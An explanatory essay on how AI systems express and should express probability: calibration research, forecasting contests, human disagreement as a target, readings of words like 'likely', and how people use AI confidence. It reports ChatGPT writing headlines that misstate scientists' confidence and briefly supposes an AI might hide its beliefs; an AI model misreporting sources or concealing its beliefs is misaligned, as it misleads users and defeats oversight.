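Their example is a biased coin. Suppose it lands heads 60% of the time, and a model has to complete the sentence "The coin landed on". Three different numbers could be the right probability for "heads":

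- If the model imitates text, the number should match how often people write "heads" in such sentences. This might be 70%, because people don't report coin tosses in proportion to how they land.
- If the model tries to be right as often as possible, the number should be 100%. Always saying "heads" is right 60% of the time, while saying it 60% of the time is right only 52% of the time.
- If the number is to describe the coin, it should be 60%.

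Language models first learn to imitate text, and later training rewards them for good answers. Neither stage aims to make the probability a model assigns to a reply match the probability of the event it describes. The same event can also be described in different words, so "heads" and "it came up heads" may split the probability between them. Wagner and Abend conclude that a model should state the probability as part of its answer, so that "60%" can be the correct reply.

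Next-word probabilities can help rank answers by reliability, but they are not a reliable measure of the chance that a claim is true. Damani and colleagues averaged the probabilities of the words in each answer from the model they had trained for correctness only. The calibration error was 0.36, about as bad as for the model's stated confidence. A reasoning model has usually settled on its final answer before writing it, so the words get a high probability whether or not the answer is true. Yet given one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher probability 72% of the time, slightly better than the stated confidence of the model trained for calibration. On the other sets of questions, this fell to 60%, compared with 68% for the stated confidence of the model trained for calibration.

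Stating a probability doesn't make it accurate either. The same model's stated confidences were almost worthless until the reward depended on them.

### Forecasting

Forecasting contests are a good test of a model's probabilities because they ask about events that haven't happened yet. The model can't have memorised the outcomes, as it may have memorised the answers to a quiz.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. Wilson (2026) reported the latest round on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. The professionals led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

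The best individual forecasters are still human. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. Adding more bots to the team didn't help, as a team of all 274 lost to the professionals by about 12 points per question.

Other contests also suggest that the best systems are close to the best people. In August, de Neufville (2026) wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that he now thought AI was close to human performance, though he had not thought so a year earlier. When he wrote, a bot was leading the summer Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, and AI systems held five of the top ten places.

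The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, where the current price is a good forecast. The pseudonymous Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, points out that entrants could see this price. As of 11 August, none of the 527 forecasters, human or AI, had beaten the price by more than luck could explain, given the number of comparisons. A system could therefore do well on these questions by copying the price. This objection applies only to the market questions, and the superforecasters hadn't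 clearly beaten the price either.

A contest score depends on how informative the forecasts are as well as how well calibrated they are, so a bot can tie with professionals even if fewer than 70% of its 70% forecasts come true. The leading entrants also do more than put a question to a single model. The system from the company Cassi, for example, breaks a question into parts, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. A chatbot's quick reply of "70%", given without these steps, may be much less reliable.

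### What developers ask of their models

AI companies also write down how they want their models to express uncertainty. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, including honesty and transparency, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026. Honesty and transparency includes being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI says that its current models don't fully meet the new Spec and that it is exploring new training methods, according to a Reuters report carried by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026).

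Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its model Claude. Under the January 2026 version, calibration is part of honesty, and Claude should acknowledge uncertainty when it matters and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules for action, and Anthropic's as an attempt to shape character.

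Under either approach, telling a model to be honest about its uncertainty may achieve little. Damani and colleagues trained one model only for correctness, then told it to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence. The instruction reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration reward had an error of 0.09 even without this analysis, and 0.03 with it. But that reward depends on an answer key, which developers don't have for moral and political questions on which people disagree.

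## Should an AI's probability match the facts or people's judgements?

Suppose an AI gives a 70% probability that an online post is hateful. This could mean that "hateful" has a 70% chance of being the right answer, or that 70% of people would call the post hateful. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, point out that AI researchers use such probabilities in both senses, and often define calibration in words that fit either. If a model splits its probability evenly between two answers, a user can't tell whether people are evenly divided or the model is uncertain which answer is right.

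A model's uncertainty can be unrelated to how much people disagree. For example, a model can be certain that people are split 70 to 30 over a post, or unsure about a question on which every expert agrees.

### A perfect match that looks miscalibrated

Researchers often ask several people to label each item in a test and treat the majority's answer as correct. Suppose people split 70 to 30 on every item, and a model reproduces that split exactly. Its most probable answer is always the majority's, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence is always 70%. Its expected calibration error is therefore 30 percentage points. The model could remove this error only by assigning 100% probability to the majority's answer, which would misrepresent what people think.

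In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) found the same problem in real data. They used ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which 100 people judged whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, if a man is holding a guitar on a stage, does it follow that he is a musician? All the pairs had already divided an earlier group of five people. A hypothetical model whose probabilities matched the votes had a calibration error of 0.25. RoBERTa, a real language model that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time, had a lower error of 0.14.

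One proposal is to compare the model's probabilities with people's votes on each item. If people split 70 to 30 and the model says 90 to 10, the distance is 0.20, the amount of probability that would have to move for the two to match. By this measure, temperature scaling, a common way of improving calibration, achieved little. It divides a model's raw scores by a single number, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities, and a temperature above 1 makes the model less confident. Temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03, but the model's average distance from the votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Its probabilities were far from the votes on fewer items, but they were also very close on fewer items.

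### Votes are evidence, not probabilities

Wagner and Abend, who argued that a model should state its probabilities in words, object that an answer's share of votes is not the probability that it is true. In a 2022 survey, about 10% of American adults said that the Earth is flat. A model that has learned the science shouldn't give that claim a probability of 10%. If it picked its answers at random to match public opinion, it would confidently tell about one user in ten that the Earth is flat, and no user would learn that people disagree.

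A vote share can also understate the probability that the majority is right. Suppose 11 judges decide a factual question, and each independently has a 70% chance of being right. On average, 70% of the votes are correct, but the majority, meaning at least six judges, is right about 92% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that under these conditions the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows.

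Once the votes are in, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the majority is right. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, derives the formula

r × pᵐ / (r × pᵐ + (1 − r) × (1 − p)ᵐ),

where r is the prior probability of the majority's answer, p is each judge's chance of being right, and m is the number of votes by which the majority won. The share of the votes doesn't appear in it. With p = 0.7, the probability that a defendant is guilty would be:

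| Votes for guilty and not guilty | Share for guilty | Probability of guilt, prior of 50% | Probability of guilt, prior of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 5 | 55% | 70% | 2% |
| 7 to 3 | 70% | 97% | 23% |
| 14 to 6 | 70% | 99.9% | 90% |

A 70% share of the votes can therefore go with a probability of 23% or of 99.9%.

List also shows that, on this model, a vote of 507 to 493 is stronger evidence than a vote of 12 to 0, because the margin is 14 votes instead of 12. This is a good reason to doubt the model's assumptions. If 1,000 independent judges were each right 70% of the time, about 700 should agree. A near-tie would suggest that the judges were much less reliable than that, or weren't independent.

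### When judges make the same mistakes

Judges' votes may not be independent, even if the judges vote in secret and have never met. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that anything that influences several votes at once can make them wrong together. For example, jurors hear the same witnesses, and scientists may share a method or a false hypothesis.

Suppose the evidence is clear in 80% of cases, and each of the 11 judges has an 80% chance of being right in those. In the other 20% the evidence is misleading, perhaps because a lying witness seems honest, and each judge has only a 30% chance. Each judge is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority is now right only about 81% of the time instead of 92%. With thousands more judges, the majority would be right in nearly every clear case and wrong in nearly every misleading one, so it would be right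 about 80% of the time.

Converting a vote share into a probability of truth requires knowing how reliable the judges are and which mistakes they share. People who label data for AI usually see the same short text with the same missing context, so their errors may be far from independent. The text that language models learn from is a worse record of opinion than these labels because, as Wagner and Abend note, people tend to write about what is unusual, and some groups write far more than others.

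Their objection is decisive when the judges are trying to find out a fact. It is weaker for questions like the one about the man with the guitar, which are the kind Baan and colleagues were writing about. If competent English speakers disagree about what a sentence implies, it is hard to say what would make the minority wrong.

### Matching a randomly chosen person

In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (March 2026), Tao, Luo and colleagues measured what happens when engineers calibrate a model to majority answers on items that divide people. They first tested this on artificial data with two groups of clearly labelled items and a third on which people split 70 to 30. Temperature scaling fitted to the majority answers made the model more confident. This reduced the calibration error against those answers from 3.3% to 1.1%, so an engineer who checked only them would have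 thought the model had improved, but the error against individual people's answers rose from 6.3% to 9.6%.

They then tested two models on each of four real collections of images or text. They adjusted each model by temperature scaling, using either the majority answer, all the votes, or one randomly chosen vote per item as the target. The table gives the calibration error against individual votes for one model on each collection.

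| Items | Votes per item | Target: majority answer | Target: all votes | Target: one random vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | About 51, from people | 4.3% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| ChaosNLI sentence pairs | 100, from people | 10.6% | 3.2% | 2.8% |
| Skin lesions (ISIC 2019) | 9, simulated | 18.7% | 9.8% | 10.1% |
| Skin lesions (DermaMNIST) | 5, simulated | 22.3% | 5.1% | 5.1% |

Fitting to one random vote per item works about as well as fitting to all the votes because the errors average out. If 100 items each split people 70 to 30, about 70 of the random votes will be for the more popular answer, whereas a majority label will pick it all 100 times. More flexible adjustments fitted to the majority answers did no better than temperature scaling, so the problem was using majority answers as the target.

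Tao and colleagues also tried a method that needs only majority answers and uses the model's uncertainty in place of human disagreement. It reduced the error by between 9% and 77%. It did worst with one of the skin-lesion models, whose uncertainty poorly predicted how often the simulated doctors disagreed.

The results for skin lesions are weaker evidence than those for photographs and sentences, because the researchers simulated doctors' votes from typical rates of confusion between diagnoses instead of collecting real ones. A textbook melanoma and a borderline one therefore received the same mixture of votes. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest repeating the work with chest X-rays that several radiologists have read.

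Their "true label" is also a problem, because it is the answer of a randomly chosen annotator. In their motivating example, a radiologist sees that a model is 90% confident that a lesion is malignant, and may then follow it up less carefully. She wants to know whether the patient has cancer, but a model calibrated by their method would give her the probability that another doctor would say so. If most doctors miss a rare cancer, a model that is well calibrated by this standard will be wrong about the patient. For a mole, the better target is the biopsy result, where there is one.

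### When judges split

A court has no test like a biopsy to show whether its judgement is correct. In *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2024) collected votes from the European Court of Human Rights, whose judges come from 46 countries. The data cover 17,604 decisions, each on whether a state violated a particular article of the European Convention on Human Rights. Judges were divided in about 7% of them, and most often a single judge dissented from the other six.

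When the judges disagree, it is usually about how the law applies rather than what happened, because the court doesn't normally weigh the evidence itself. The Convention's drafters deliberately left its wording flexible so that judges could adapt it to different countries. The court also gives special protection to "vulnerable" applicants, a term the Convention doesn't define. Xu and colleagues found somewhat more disagreement in cases with vulnerable applicants, and slightly more when the accused state was a strong democracy. These are only correlations, but they fit the idea that judges disagree about social and political context.

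Suppose the court votes 6 to 1 that a state violated an article. If the Convention already settles the question, each vote is evidence about the right answer. With independent judges who are each right 70% of the time and a prior of 50%, List's formula gives the majority a 98.6% chance of being right. Real judges hear the same arguments and discuss the case, so the true figure would be lower. But if the law leaves the question open until the court decides it, the dissenting judge hasn't made a mistake. The 6 to 1 vote then fully describes the disagreement, and there is no separate probability of being right for a model to match.

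Past decisions make this harder to settle, because the court relies on them in later cases. A majority's interpretation may become the law, and a judge ten years later can then get that law wrong.

A lawyer advising a client can avoid the philosophical question by estimating the probability that the court will rule for the client. That probability still differs from the share of judges on the client's side. If each of seven judges independently has a 70% chance of voting for the client, the client has an 87% chance of winning a majority.

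Xu and colleagues tested small models built on LegalBERT, and these matched the judges poorly. On split decisions, their average distance from the votes was 0.41, and training them on the votes instead of the outcomes hardly changed it. Temperature scaling cut the calibration error against the outcomes from 0.24 to 0.03 by pushing every probability towards 50%. This brought the models closer to the votes on split decisions, but took them further away on unanimous ones, which are far more common.

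### Choosing a target

When there is a fact to find, the probability should match the fact. An AI can use people's votes as evidence, and should give them more weight when the voters are reliable and have different sources of information.

For questions of interpretation, such as whether a message sounds rude, the user usually wants to know what share of readers would take it that way. The answer also depends on the instructions given to the people who labelled the data. In their 2024 paper, Baan and colleagues distinguish instructions that invite people to give their own views from instructions to apply a single standard. If a website tells its moderators to follow its definition of hate speech, a moderator can misapply it, and a model can have a probability of being right. Disagreement among moderators isn't an error if the website asks them what they personally find hateful.

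Moral questions are harder because people dispute whether moral facts exist. Condorcet's theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is controversial whether questions about values and preferences have one. Even if moral facts exist, people raised in the same society may share moral mistakes. An AI that matched the opinions of free citizens in ancient Athens would have given a low probability to the claim that slavery is wrong. It is safer for an AI to report whose opinions it is describing and how they are divided, separately from any credence of its own in the moral claim.

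An AI can give one number for the facts and another for people's judgements. A claim about judgements, such as "About 70% of adults in this country think this is wrong", is itself factual, and a survey can test it. Baan and colleagues recommend that a model's probabilities over the possible answers represent the variation among people, with a separate estimate of how likely the model is to be mistaken. Wagner and Abend propose that the model describe in its answer how people disagree. Either approach is better than using one number for both the facts and people's judgements.

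### What a majority label hides

Suppose 3 out of 10 people find one post hateful and nobody objects to another. Majority voting labels both posts "not hateful", and a model trained on these labels learns to treat them alike. In *CROWD-CALIBRATOR*, Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) argue that majority voting removes minority voices from decisions about safety. They built a system that answers only when its probabilities are close to an estimate of how people would vote.

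For hate speech, the researchers made the estimate by training a small model to imitate each of several people who had labelled more than 2,000 posts. The system was about as good as existing methods at deciding when to abstain on hate speech, and better on sentence pairs. But if the model and people are both evenly split over a post, the system would answer, because the model's probabilities are close to the split among people. The researchers therefore tried a version that also counts the model's own uncertainty as a reason to abstain.

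The share of votes can also hide a minority's view. Suppose a fifth of the people labelling a post belong to the group it insults. All of them find it hateful, but only one in eight of the others does, so 30% of the labellers call it hateful. Another post might also get 30%, but with members of the group no more likely than anyone else to find it hateful. A model that learned only the shares would treat the two posts alike. One random vote per item, which was enough for Tao and colleagues to set a temperature, wouldn't reveal the difference either. To find it, researchers need several people's labels for each post and some information about who gave them, and most datasets for language models have neither.

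## How do people read and use an AI's probabilities?

Chatbots often express probabilities in words. A patient who reads that a side effect is "unlikely" has to guess what number the word stands for, and people's guesses differ widely.

### What "likely" means to people

*Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviews 33 studies of how the public interprets words such as "rare" and "common". The average reading of "rare" ranged from 7% to 21% across studies, and the average reading of "common" from 34% to 71%. European Commission guidelines reserve "rare" on drug labels for side effects that affect between 0.01% and 0.1% of patients. Across the studies, people took it to mean about 10%, at least a hundred times as much.

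Experts also disagree about what "likely" means. In a Scottish study, *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took it to mean 50% or less, and one took it to mean 8 slopes in 100. These forecasters may have felt that even a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche is high. Official definitions differ too. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66–100% to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and 60–90% to NATO.

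One person may use "likely" fairly consistently for anything above 50%, while another reserves it for anything above 75%. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports this pattern from several reviews, though some studies find that even one person's reading changes with context. For example, people think "possible" indicates a higher probability when a doctor is talking about deafness than about insomnia, even if the two conditions are equally common (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025, *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*).

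Most patients would rather have numbers. In 10 of the 12 groups that researchers asked, the majority preferred numbers, either alone or alongside words.

### What "likely" means to models

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compared the probabilities that 19 models assigned to 11 words and phrases, from "impossible" to "certain", with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the words in the same order as people and gave similar probabilities for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but higher ones for the other words. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. The human average is misleading, because some people read "possible" as close to zero and others as close to 50%.

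The models' average numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" were also more symmetrical, adding up to about 96%, compared with 85% for people.

A model might interpret a probability word differently from how it uses it. To check this, the researchers gave each model a probability, asked for a word that described it, and then asked separately what probability the word meant. On average, GPT-5.5's answer was within 4.5 percentage points of the original number, and Claude Haiku 4.5's was within 15. A model that always answered 50% would be off by about 25 points, and four small models did worse than that.

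With the more consistent models, the mismatch can therefore mislead readers. If a model writes "possible" for a chance of about one half, an average reader will take it to mean 37%. If it writes that side effects are unlikely, the reader may feel more reassured than the model's estimate warrants. However, the researchers used only one wording of the question, and people may read these words differently now than they did in the older studies.

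Another approach is to measure how often a model is right when it uses a phrase, regardless of what the phrase is supposed to mean. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, first compiled a table of the numbers people give to 115 phrases and used it to convert the phrases in models' answers into confidences. For GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, these confidences helped to tell right answers from wrong ones in seven of eight tests. But on one set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4o's wrong answers tended to contain more confident phrases than its right ones.

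They then fitted a separate table to each model. If the answers that a model calls "likely" are right 90% of the time, its table gives "likely" a value of about 90%. They estimated the values of rare phrases partly from phrases with similar meanings. The new tables identified wrong answers about as well as methods that need several answers to each question. The tables are useful for software that monitors a model, but a person reading a chatbot's reply won't have that model's table, so a stated number would be simpler if it is well calibrated.

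### When the model has its own opinion

Models also interpret other people's words for probability, for example when they summarise a report. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can do this without mixing in their own beliefs. The models were given sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her flight will land around 6pm" and asked how probable Maria thinks it is. For 14 phrases like "likely", 7 of the 10 models gave numbers much like those of 94 people.

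The researchers then replaced the flight with claims the models could check against their own knowledge, such as the name of Peru's capital. This shouldn't change the right answer, because the question is about Maria's belief. But the models gave the same phrase a higher probability when the claim was true than when it was false. People did this too, but much less.

The same thing happened when the researchers asked ChatGPT to write headlines for two invented news items. In one, scientists thought it "probable" that human activity is the main driver of climate change, and ChatGPT wrote that they "conclude" it is. In the other, scientists thought it "probable" that early vaccination raises the risk of autism, and ChatGPT wrote only of a "possible link". The second headline may do less harm than an accurate one, since early vaccination does not raise the risk of autism, but it misreports what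 the scientists in the story believed. Readers can't weigh a source's opinion against the model's when the headline blends the two.

These models were from 2024, and newer ones may separate the two better. The later study by Petridis and colleagues doesn't show whether they do, because it presented the words without a claim.

### Calibrated numbers that still mislead

Numbers avoid the problems of vocabulary, but even a calibrated probability from an AI may be hard for a person to use. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, give a mathematical reason. They consider someone who has to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to treat a patient, and who has both her own confidence and the AI's. They assume that if a rational person would treat at some pair of confidences, she would also treat if either one were higher.

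They prove that in some situations nobody who follows this rule can make the best decisions, even if the AI is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence is a useful guide. In a small example with 600 patients, treatment is worthwhile if the chance of illness is above 50%.

| | AI says 20% | AI says 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor doubts the illness | 400 patients, 80 ill (20%) | 100 patients, 80 ill (80%) |
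| Doctor suspects the illness | No patients | 100 patients, 40 ill (40%) |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, since 120 of the 200 patients (60%) in the right-hand column are ill. The doctor's suspicions are informative too. Of the patients she suspects, 40% are ill, compared with 32% of those she doesn't.

But when the AI says 60%, her suspicion is a sign that the patient is probably well. This could happen if a common medicine both raises the result of the blood test that the AI relies on and causes the rash that makes her suspicious. The best policy is to treat patients only when the AI says 60% and she doubts that they are ill, which gives the right decision for 460 of the 600. A doctor who follows the rule can't use this policy, because it requires her to treat patients when she doubts the illness but not when she suspects it. The best she can do is treat everyone in the right-hand column,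 which is right for 440.

A doctor who saw this table could reasonably break the rule. But doctors don't have such a table, and they probably wouldn't guess that their suspicions sometimes point the wrong way.

### Aligning the AI's confidence with the person's

The AI's confidence is aligned with the person's if the event is never less likely when both confidences are higher, or when one is higher and the other is the same. The alignment error is the largest drop in likelihood that breaks this condition. In the example it is 40 percentage points, because the chance of illness falls from 80% to 40% when the doctor is more suspicious and the AI's number is the same. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that if the error is zero, a person who follows the rule can make the best decisions possible from the two confidences. If the error is small, her decisions can be close to the best.

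One way to achieve this is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the person's confidence. Ordinary calibration allows the AI to assign 60% to a group of patients when some have an 80% chance of illness and others 40%. If the AI is told whether the doctor suspects the illness, it can assign 80% to the first group and 40% to the second. The doctor then treats patients whose probability is above 50% and is right for 460 patients.

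This always works because the AI's numbers are accurate at each level of the doctor's confidence. If the AI gives one group of patients a number at least as high as another group's, the first group must be at least as likely to be ill, however confident the doctor was in either group. If the numbers are off by up to 5 points within each level, the alignment error can't exceed 10 points, because the numbers for the two groups can each be off by 5.

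To use this method, a hospital would have to record each doctor's opinion before showing her the AI's, and collect enough outcomes at every level of confidence.

In a first check on real people, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez analysed 15,063 predictions by 471 Americans. The participants dated paintings, spotted sarcasm, identified cities from photographs and guessed people's incomes, and stated their confidence before and after seeing an AI's. Whatever their initial confidence, they raised it more when the AI's was higher, much as the rule assumes. People did better with the AI's help than without it on all four tasks. They did better than the AI alone only at identifying cities, the task with the best alignment. But the tasks differed in many other ways, so alignment may not explain that result.

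### The card game

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, ran a card-game experiment with 703 people in which they could change the alignment without changing the AI. In each of 24 rounds, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black ones and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile. The player then saw the AI's probability that the card was red and could change the guess. Each correct final guess earned 12 pence.

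The AI's probabilities were calibrated by design. For each number it gave, half the piles contained somewhat more red cards than the number implied, and half contained somewhat fewer. The researchers changed the alignment by choosing which cards the players saw:

- One group saw a fair sample. Its alignment error was 6 percentage points.
- A second group saw extra red cards from the redder piles and extra black cards from the blacker ones. Its error was 10 points.
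- A third group saw extra black cards from the redder piles and extra red cards from the blacker ones. These players tended to be more confident of red when there was less of it, like the doctor whose suspicions pointed the wrong way, and the error was 20 points.

When their first guesses were wrong, players in the two better-aligned groups switched to the better colour at least 15 percentage points more often than players in the third group. All three groups had the same calibrated AI, so calibration can't explain the difference. In the better-aligned groups, the AI also contradicted first guesses more often, which gave it more chances to correct players and, in some rounds, to mislead them.

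A fourth group saw the same kinds of cards as the third, but with an AI that the researchers had recalibrated at each level of players' confidence, using data from 302 other participants. The recalibration cut the alignment error from 20 points to 12. Players picked the better colour slightly more often, by about 2 percentage points, and the evidence for this was strong only in rounds where their first guess had been right.

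The theory doesn't fully explain these results. The researchers calculated how well a player could have done in each group by following the rule perfectly, and the differences between groups were tiny. Players in the third group fell further behind than those differences explain. They may have found it harder to work out when to trust the AI.

### Learning when to trust the AI

A mathematical result from May 2026 supports this explanation. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) study how much someone loses while learning from experience how to use an AI. They measure this by regret, the total utility lost over a series of decisions compared with using the best policy from the start.

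Suppose the person has H levels of confidence, the AI has B, and there are T decisions. Without alignment, what the person learns about one combination of confidences says nothing about the others. For any way of learning, there is some situation in which the regret grows at least in proportion to

√(H × B × T).

With perfect alignment, the best policy is much simpler. For each level of her own confidence, the person needs only a threshold above which the AI's number should persuade her to act. With 4 levels of her own and 10 of the AI's, she has 4 thresholds to learn instead of 40 separate answers. The researchers give a learning method whose regret grows no faster than in proportion to

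√(H × T × log T).

B has dropped out, so an AI that gives finer-grained probabilities is no harder to learn from.

They tested the method on data from the card game and the four earlier tasks, none of which was perfectly aligned. It lost less than a method that learned each combination separately, except on the income task. In that task, the outcome often became less likely as the AI's confidence rose, so a threshold was the wrong kind of policy.

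The learners in these tests were algorithms, so the results don't show that people would learn faster too. The mathematics also assumes that the person finds out what happened after every decision, but a bank, for example, never finds out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan.

### Self-confidence drifts towards the AI's

Recalibrating an AI to a person's confidence also assumes that her confidence keeps the same meaning. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *As Confidence Aligns* that working with an AI can change that meaning. They asked 270 people to guess from basic facts whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each person answered 40 questions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time and 80% confident on average. Without its help, people were right about 64% of the time.

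During the second stage, people's average confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's, and some of this change remained in the third stage, after the AI had gone. It made no clear difference whether the AI advised people, shared the decision with them or made the decision while they watched. When people learned after each question whether they had been right, their confidence moved less, and the lasting change was no longer statistically clear.

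People's accuracy hardly changed, so the drift of their confidence toward the AI's made calibration worse for most of them. In the second stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but still less confident than the AI, so moving closer to the AI's 80% confidence took them further from their own accuracy. In the first stage, more accurate participants were also slightly more confident, but this relationship disappeared in the later stages.

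The experiment had no group that worked without an AI throughout, so practice may explain some of the change. Practice is unlikely to explain all of it, because some people who began more confident than the AI became less confident.

Working with an AI can change how confident people are, which is a problem for calibrating within levels of confidence. Suppose a hospital measures how often patients are ill when a doctor is 60% confident that they are, and she then works with the AI for a year. If the same evidence now makes her 75% confident, the hospital's figures no longer apply to her, and it would have to measure again. Regularly telling her how often her own judgements are right would also help.

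### Deferring to an expert

When should someone simply take over another's probability? Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, starts with a weather forecaster. To treat her as an expert is to adopt a credence of 60% in rain on learning that hers is 60%, and to do the same for any other number she might give. If P stands for one's own credences and P′ for the adviser's, then for any claim H about the weather,

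P(H | the adviser's credences are P′) = P′(H).

This makes sense only if the forecaster judges the evidence well and has all the relevant information that the other person has. Suppose the other person has been secretly seeding the clouds to make it rain. The forecaster doesn't know this and gives rain a probability of 5%. Adopting her 5% would be a mistake, and so would ignoring her. The right credence is the one she would have if she knew about the seeding:

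P(H | the adviser's credences are P′) = P′(H | X),

where X is everything relevant that the person knows and the adviser doesn't. Elga calls an adviser whom one treats in this way a guru.

The same rule can apply to an AI. Suppose an AI gives malaria a probability of 10% based on a patient's records. The doctor then learns that the patient has just returned from a region where malaria is common. If the AI's probability of such a trip is six times as high for a patient with malaria as for one without it, the odds of malaria rise from 1:9 to 6:9, and the doctor should adopt a probability of 40%.

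With a language model, she can add the trip to the prompt and ask again, which is easier than finding out what a human expert would think. But many models give inconsistent answers to related questions, so the new probability may differ from the one implied by the model's other answers. She can check by also asking how likely the trip would be with and without malaria.

### When not to adopt the AI's number

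Elga thinks that complete deference is rarely reasonable. If a weather forecaster announced that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, her listeners should conclude that something had gone wrong with her rather than expect eggplants. People should likewise distrust an AI's probability if it is far outside the plausible range, or if nobody has tested the AI on that kind of question.

Elga's rule for advisers who deserve only partial trust is to ask what probability you would have given, before working through the question, to being right in a disagreement of this kind. In his example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split the bill for a modest dinner, and one gets $28 each while the other gets $280. The first can still be confident, because the person whose answer looks absurd has usually made the mistake.

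A person shouldn't favour her own judgement just because it is hers. Suppose a doctor and an AI have equally good records, but she assumes that she is right in 70% of their disagreements. After a hundred disagreements, she would conclude, without having checked any outcomes, that she had been right about 70 times and was clearly the better judge. If she assumed instead that the AI was right 70% of the time, she would conclude just as easily that it was better. She needs to check outcomes to learn which of them is better, and on which kinds of case.

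The table of 600 patients contains this kind of evidence. When the doctor suspects the illness and the AI's probability is 60%, the patient is ill 40% of the time, so she shouldn't adopt the 60% even though the AI is calibrated. If the hospital recalibrates the AI using her first opinion, its probability for these patients will be 40%, and she can adopt that. The 40% already takes her suspicion into account, so she shouldn't raise it for that reason. She should change it only for something that neither the AI nor her first opinion reflected, such as a trip the patient mentions on the way out.

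## Can beliefs be told apart from values by watching choices?

So far, doctors and AIs have mostly been asked how confident they are. But their answers can be inaccurate, and an AI might have reasons to hide what it believes. Ramsey and Savage offered a way to infer an agent's credences from its choices instead. According to Savage's theorem, only one set of credences fits the choices of an agent that meets his conditions.

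Watching choices might not be enough to tell beliefs from values, as a thought experiment about two donors shows. April and Autumn are billionaires who pay for malaria nets. Both think that research on making AI safe has a 0.001% chance of working, and that success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives. The research is therefore worth 100,000 lives in expectation, fewer than the nets would save. Later, both switch to funding the research. April has seen new evidence and now puts the chance of success at 10%. Autumn still puts it at 0.001%, but she has come to care about future generations and now values success at 100 trillion lives. Each now values the research at a billion lives in expectation, so they make the same donations even though April changed her beliefs and Autumn changed her values.

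The difference between beliefs and values matters to anyone who wants to influence people's choices. Mononen's *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* gives the example of a government that wants more people to wear seat belts. If people find the belts uncomfortable, the government should have them redesigned. If people think only reckless drivers have accidents, it should run an information campaign.

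An observer might tell the donors apart by offering them a bet. April would pay up to $100 for a ticket that pays $1,000 if the research succeeds, and Autumn would pay up to 1 cent. But this works only if $1,000 is worth as much to each of them whether or not the research succeeds. Savage's uniqueness result depends on an assumption of this kind, and an observer can't check it by watching choices.

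### State-dependent utility

An agent has state-dependent utility if the value of an outcome to the agent depends on which state of the world holds. The man who bet on the end of the world during the 1999 eclipse is an extreme case. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) gives a more ordinary one, adapted from an example in letters between Savage and the economist Robert Aumann. A paralysed man may or may not recover within a year, and his wife would enjoy money more if he recovered and they could spend it together.

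Suppose she is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. Buying it would gain her a net $90,000 if he stays paralysed and lose her $10,000 if he recovers. If a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases, her credence that he will stay paralysed is 10%, because 0.1 × 90,000 = 0.9 × 10,000. If a dollar is worth three times as much to her when he recovers, the loss counts as $30,000 and her credence is 25%. An observer who sees only her choice can't tell which credence she has.

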